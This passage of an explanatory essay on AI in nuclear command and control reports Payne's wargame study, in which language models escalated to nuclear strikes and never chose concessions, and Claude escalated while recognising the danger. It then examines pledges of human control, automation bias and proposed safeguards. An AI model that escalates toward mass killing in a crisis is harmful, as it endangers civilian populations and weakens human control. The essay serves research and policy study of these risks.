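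All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the game's accident rule. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The rule turned them into an attack on cities, and the opponent had no way to know that this was an accident.

The models could also have chosen any of eight concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but no model ever did during the tournament. The most any model did to calm a crisis was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all moves.

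#### How the pairing and the deadline changed the outcome

The same crisis developed very differently depending on which models were playing. In one scenario, allies were watching to see whether a leader would back down. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis reached a threat against cities and ended after 16 turns. If this also holds for real systems, *g* depends on the pair of systems and cannot be found by testing either one alone.

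A model's past behaviour could also mislead its opponent. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of them, but it reached that level in every game with a deadline. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, just before the attacks that ended in all-out war.

Payne attributes much of this change to time pressure, but he acknowledges he could not separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines included those in which leaders feared a first strike or the overthrow of their government. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a time limit.

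James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, has argued that using AI in strategic decisions would be destabilising because it would replace human empathy and intuition. Payne's results complicate this argument because the models often described their opponents' fears and motives perceptively. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but escalated anyway, reasoning that backing down would invite other challenges.

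#### What the prompts and rules encouraged

The instructions pushed the models towards war in some scenarios. In the "First Strike Crisis", a model was told that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that the side striking first would probably survive and that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." This is the reciprocal fear Schelling described, with most of the doubt removed. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude, playing the same scenario in another game, noted "significant gaps" in its intelligence, began by pulling its forces back and later won.

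The scoring also mattered because it often rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' military forces, but the rules for winning did not include the number of deaths. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, one of whom was unpredictable and willing to take high risks.

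Other research suggests that such details can change the result. Payne writes that Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes to an earlier experiment substantially reduced escalation.

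#### Why these games do not give the probability of war

Payne's results are good evidence that capable models can escalate to nuclear use, and that a model that seems cautious in one situation may not be in another. Payne chose seven dangerous scenarios rather than a typical sample of crises, so the 95 percent figure is not an estimate of how likely a real crisis managed by AI would be to go nuclear. Even within those scenarios, 21 games are too few to give precise rates.

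After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The other 75 percent can't be used as the missing *g*, the chance that one response sets off a larger one, because it includes opponents who continued at the same level. The figure also comes from a game that rewarded escalation.

Estimating the risk of a real war would require knowing how often crises occur, how much authority governments give machines and how the people around those machines would behave. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model advising a president could still influence the choice, but the president might ignore it, ask it a different question or telephone the other side. None of the players in these games had a human leader who could do that.

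## Keeping time and a human decision between warning and response

A president can question a machine's advice or telephone the other side only if there is time and the decision is still open. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but their promises apply mainly to the order to fire. They do not specify how much of the preceding work a machine may do.

### What governments have promised

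In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had until then resisted saying so publicly, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes. Neither country was about to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, as quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

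President Trump's talks with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 had a less certain result. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). That account does not mention weapons.

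Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Neither the declaration nor the Chinese account of the talks contains the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described. Neither side had explained how that agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The evidence that China accepted a rule about military decisions is therefore one American official's description.

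| Commitment | Operative words | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Any mention of AI, and which actions count as critical |
| US Congress, policy statement | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | How the president reaches the decision |
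| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Who or what interprets the warning, writes the menu and recommends an option |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Nuclear weapons by name, what "involved" means, and any agreed text |

A machine that reads the sensors, writes three options, ranks them and gives the president two minutes to approve the first would satisfy the last three commitments. Only the 2022 pledge might rule it out, because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that execute it. An early American draft of an international declaration on military AI contained similar language. Shanahan, the retired general who rejected an American dead hand in 2019, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025)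 that the published version did not refer to nuclear weapons.

Even automatic mode might satisfy a pledge of human control, because Lowther and McGiffin could argue that the president had already made the decision in peacetime and that the machine was only carrying it out. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the 2024 pledge as covering the "final decision", but that phrase also doesn't specify when the decision must be made. Governments would have to promise that a person will decide after the attack has been detected, knowing what the sensors have reported.

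United Nations votes have shown wide support for human control, but they are not binding. In 2023 a resolution on autonomous weapons, which did not deal with nuclear weapons, passed by 164 votes to five, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining, as Breaking Defense reported. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems with more than 100 countries in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States and China later declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

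### What machines already do

The gap between warning and response matters because AI is becoming part of the work that precedes a decision. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who quoted him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), warned that some advocates also want AI to help leaders select options.

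Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system.

Shanahan was concerned about the systems around nuclear decisions. An intelligence summary written with AI could shape what a president believes about an opponent, even if nobody in the room knows AI was used. Shanahan wants American leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text and images, in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but leaders could not tell from a label whether a paragraph written with AI is right.

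### Automation bias

A person who approves a machine's recommendation is a safeguard only if they would notice a bad one. Automation bias makes this less likely. People may follow wrong advice even when other instruments contradict it, or miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in 1999 among people using a reliable but imperfect aid in a simulated flight task. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

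Suppose a machine recommends the wrong option five times in 100, and an officer reviews every recommendation. If the officer checks each one independently and catches four of the five errors, one gets through. If the officer has come to trust the machine and catches only one, four get through, even though a human is still in the loop.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most prone to this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied their descriptions of the adviser's competence.

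People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected how much people relied on the advice.

The participants were members of the public, and their mistakes had no consequences for them, so the results do not give an error rate for generals or presidents. But many political leaders probably know a little about AI, and judging a nuclear warning would be about as hard a task as anyone could face. The findings suggest that a brief introduction to a system could be worse than none if it builds confidence without teaching people how the system fails.

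### Too much information

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a technology and security researcher at Stanford University, worry more about how a machine might affect the person in control than about the machine seizing control. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that existing systems could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify their mental blind spots and speed up an escalating crisis.

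One of those blind spots is psychic numbing, a subject of Slovic's earlier research. People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk, so the difference between one million and two million deaths may hardly register. A machine could compare options using accurate casualty figures and still leave a president with little sense of what those figures meant.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) recommends training and decision aids that allow for such limits, including the tendency to be misled by comparisons. For example, a strike expected to kill 500,000 people may look moderate when listed beside one expected to kill 50 million. A good display would also show what would happen if the president ordered neither.

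These arguments apply established psychology to a situation that researchers cannot reproduce. They also support using a well-designed program, since it could remove clutter. Chambers and colleagues recommended better tools for presenting critical information to a president, as a supplement to conversation with advisers. But removing clutter requires deciding what the president does not need to see.

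In *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), the Arms Control Association calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. Detailed proposals already exist for some of the safeguards below. Others, such as expiry dates for stored options, are design rules that follow from the failures described in earlier sections.

### Deciding under attack

Under a policy of launch under attack, a president who receives a warning must choose between firing now and possibly losing the chance. Falcone and colleagues would replace this with "decide under attack", an idea they take from Admiral Winnefeld. The president could order a delayed strike by some or all of the forces, and would cancel it if the warning proved false. If the warning proved true and the president died or lost contact, the forces could still carry out the order.

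The proposal addresses both false alarms and the fear of decapitation. Its weakness, which Falcone and colleagues acknowledge, is that an enemy might make several systems show a convincing false attack and then cut communications before the president could cancel. They think the delay and backup links would make this unlikely.

Much depends on what the crews do if they hear nothing more. If they fire when the delay ends, the launch goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, even though a person gave the original order. If a president gives such an order on a false alarm, a 1 percent chance that the cancellation does not get through is also a 1 percent chance of starting a war.

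A safer version would also require evidence of a nuclear explosion. American navigation satellites already carry detectors for this. But if the detectors or their links failed in 5 percent of real attacks, those attacks might go unanswered by this route. This rule resembles Perimeter's, and a person would need to judge at the end whether a single explosion was an attack or an accident.

The United States could lose many of its silo missiles if it decided how to respond while under attack. Falcone and colleagues answer that hundreds would probably survive, and that there would be fewer targets left for them because many Russian silos would be empty. Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up prompt launch. They think that having the option helps to deter an attack, while Falcone and colleagues think that having it puts pressure on a president to act.

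### Forces and commanders that can survive

Submarines, mobile launchers and protected command posts make delay easier to accept because they reduce what a government loses by waiting. A government that has them should therefore demand more certainty before launching. Chambers and colleagues also suggested practising ways to make forces harder to hit in a crisis.

It is expensive to improve communications and command posts so that leaders can wait before responding, and Kimball objects that nuclear-armed states are already "squandering hundreds of billions of dollars" on their arsenals. These improvements do not require more warheads, but governments often pay for both in the same modernisation programme. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the first strike.

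Submarines and mobile launchers may not stay survivable, either. Shanahan warned that AI could help a country track them continuously. Even an exaggerated fear of such tracking could restore the pressure to fire early.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress later ordered another. Such a review might have found in 1979 that NORAD's staff could not see the messages they were sending to other command posts, a flaw they discovered only after a false alarm.

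The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier fail-safe reviews: that equipment behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test it adequately and that human judgement remained central. The organisation wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that cover AI, including its use in intelligence and targeting.

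Reviewers need access to secrets, and a list of weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy, so governments may prefer not to share this information even with their own auditors. The Department of Defense, for instance, would not show GAO its war plan. A review can also go out of date quickly. If engineers update a model every few months, a review done every five years would soon describe an old version, so some changes would have to trigger a new review.

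Reviewers find faults in equipment and procedures more easily than faults in policy. They might confirm that a launch order would reach only the right crews, but not ask whether the response option it named made sense.

### Expiry dates and cancellation

Stored options go out of date. One remedy is to give each an expiry date and a list of the assumptions behind it, such as which countries are at war and which bases hold nuclear weapons. If the date passed or an assumption stopped being true, nobody could use the option until the president approved it again. All approvals would lapse when a new president took office, including after a president's death.

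With 20 options, each reviewed every three months, a president would have to make 80 approvals a year, which would take 40 hours at half an hour each. Most presidents have shown little interest in the nuclear football, and one who disliked the task might approve every option without reading it. A smaller menu or yearly reviews would reduce the work, but with yearly reviews the choices could be up to a year old.

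Under the rule, an option could also expire just before an attack. A system in automatic mode would then have nothing to select, which a defender of the dead hand would call a failure of deterrence. The problem is smaller in manual mode, because the system could still show the old option with a warning about what had changed.

Cancellation deals with events that no schedule can foresee, such as proof that a mutinous crew fired the missiles. A cancellation message must be as hard to forge as a launch order, or an enemy could use it to disarm the country. But if only the president can send it, it may never arrive. As a compromise, any of several senior officials could pause an order once, for a few minutes, but only the president or a successor could cancel it. An enemy who tricked an official would gain only those minutes. Officials who fear losing the silos would still object to that delay.

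### A "do nothing yet" option

Chambers and colleagues point out that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and can gather more information. They want the emergency conference run so that it does not "pressure the president to make a decision". A menu that lists only attacks adds to that pressure, because waiting then looks like a failure to choose.

Waiting should therefore appear on every menu as a prepared option. Its page would show which forces are expected to survive the next 15 minutes, which sensors would report in that time, who would take command if the president died, and when the president should reconsider. Planners would have to work out these details beforehand, as they do for a strike. A matching system could also select this option when an attack resembled none of its stored scenarios.

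The drawback is that a frightened president might choose to wait because it was easiest, and then lose missiles or communications. An opponent who learned of the option to wait might also expect hesitation. Lowther and McGiffin designed automatic mode to remove that expectation. Their objection is strongest for a state with few weapons and one vulnerable headquarters, and much weaker for one with submarines at sea.

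Chambers and colleagues also proposed more non-nuclear strike options, so that a president who felt compelled to act quickly would have an alternative. These options could help in a limited number of cases, but an opponent could misread a conventional strike near its nuclear forces.

### Crisis communication links

None of the measures above shows a leader what the other side intended. A reliable communication link between governments can help by letting one report an accident before the other responds to it. Pakistan complained that India had failed to give such a report in 2022.

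In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working during a conflict. The institute's website describes the system's purpose as preventing conflicts from starting or escalating (Cortino, *IST at STRATCOM*, 2026).

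Such links cost little compared with submarines, but they work only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary. The caller may also be lying or be an impostor. Shanahan warned that an adversary could use AI to fabricate audio or video of a leader. Codes can prove which government sent a message, but not that the message is true. Sceptics can therefore reasonably object to delaying a response on an enemy's word alone.

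A communication link is most useful when combined with one of the other safeguards. For example, a pause allows time for a call to stop a chain of reactions before an automatic launch, after which a call can only explain the launch.

### The case for speed

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, made the most careful public case for keeping a fast response. Its study, by Chambers and colleagues, drew on 33 interviews, an expert workshop and two tabletop exercises. The researchers found three situations in which the ability to use nuclear weapons promptly could help the United States:

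- An enemy has used nuclear weapons in a regional war, and a quick reply might persuade it to stop.
- An enemy is about to use more of its weapons, and a strike might destroy some of them first.
- An attack is about to destroy American forces or cut them off from the president.

They concluded that these benefits were worth preserving and recommended keeping the option of prompt launch, even though haste makes mistakes more likely. Their priorities were better-prepared advisers, more survivable forces and communications, and better information before and after an attack.

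The study supports automatic launch less strongly than it supports prompt launch. The researchers thought the regional case was the most likely of the three, and in that case a president would have hours or days to decide. The second case might allow only minutes if the warning were explicit, but the intelligence would often be ambiguous. The third case fits the dead hand best, but the preferred remedy was to make forces and communications harder to destroy. The researchers acknowledged that their conclusions rest on expert judgement, and few of the experts could have experienced a nuclear crisis.

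AI might also give leaders more time. It could combine sensor reports faster than a human staff, and Lowther and McGiffin expect stored choices to let a president start thinking before an attack begins. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to people. If a program cut an assessment from six minutes to one, the president could have five more minutes to think. But the president would gain nothing if commanders made the deadline five minutes earlier, or if the opponent's machines also became faster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that people may come to rely on AI just to keep up.

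The case for using AI is stronger before a crisis, when a missed error does not launch anything by itself. Robert Peters, writing in August 2026, wanted AI to help planners study how conflicts escalate. A program could run thousands of simulated exchanges and find that two sensible-looking rules lead to a nuclear strike in four steps. Planners would then have months to check the result and change a rule. If the simulations found no such path, that would not prove the rules safe, because planners would not know the opponent's rules and, as Shanahan notes, no current model can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

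### Why promises about software are hard to verify

Countries can count each other's missile silos from space. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, also allowed inspectors to visit bases and count warheads. It expired in 2026. A promise to keep a human in control would be harder to check, even with inspectors, because the same computer can run in manual or automatic mode, and someone could switch it after the inspectors left.

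Schwartz and Horowitz found that a state would struggle to prove it had an automatic system. Proving that it had none would be harder still, because the state would have to show that no program anywhere in its command system could send an order without a person. Shanahan says the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 command systems. Opening the code to inspection would also show an enemy where to attack it.

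Cryptography can solve a small part of the problem. A country could give inspectors a hash of a program, which is a short string of characters calculated from its code. Changing even one character of the code would almost certainly produce a different hash, so inspectors could later confirm that a computer held the same version without reading the code. They still would not know what the program did, or whether another computer did something else.

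Hardware is easier to inspect than software. Software alone cannot close a launch circuit that stays physically open until two people turn their keys. But inspectors would have to know that there was no other way to launch. Soviet missile crews had launch procedures too, but Perimeter's command rockets could launch the missiles without the crews.

The arrangements that current promises omit would be the hardest to check. No inspector at a launch centre could tell whether a person or a program had written the president's menu of options, or whether the president had questioned a recommendation or merely accepted it. Definitions also leave room for evasion. As Breaking Defense explained, China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and cannot be shut off. That definition excludes most systems that others would call autonomous.

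A promise can be worth making even if other countries can't verify it. It gives officers and engineers grounds to refuse an automatic design, and a government that breaks it risks exposure by a spy or a defector. Each country also has a reason to keep the promise for its own sake, since a mistaken launch by its machine would bring retaliation on its cities. This holds whatever the other side has installed, so a government can adopt most of these safeguards without waiting for an agreement.
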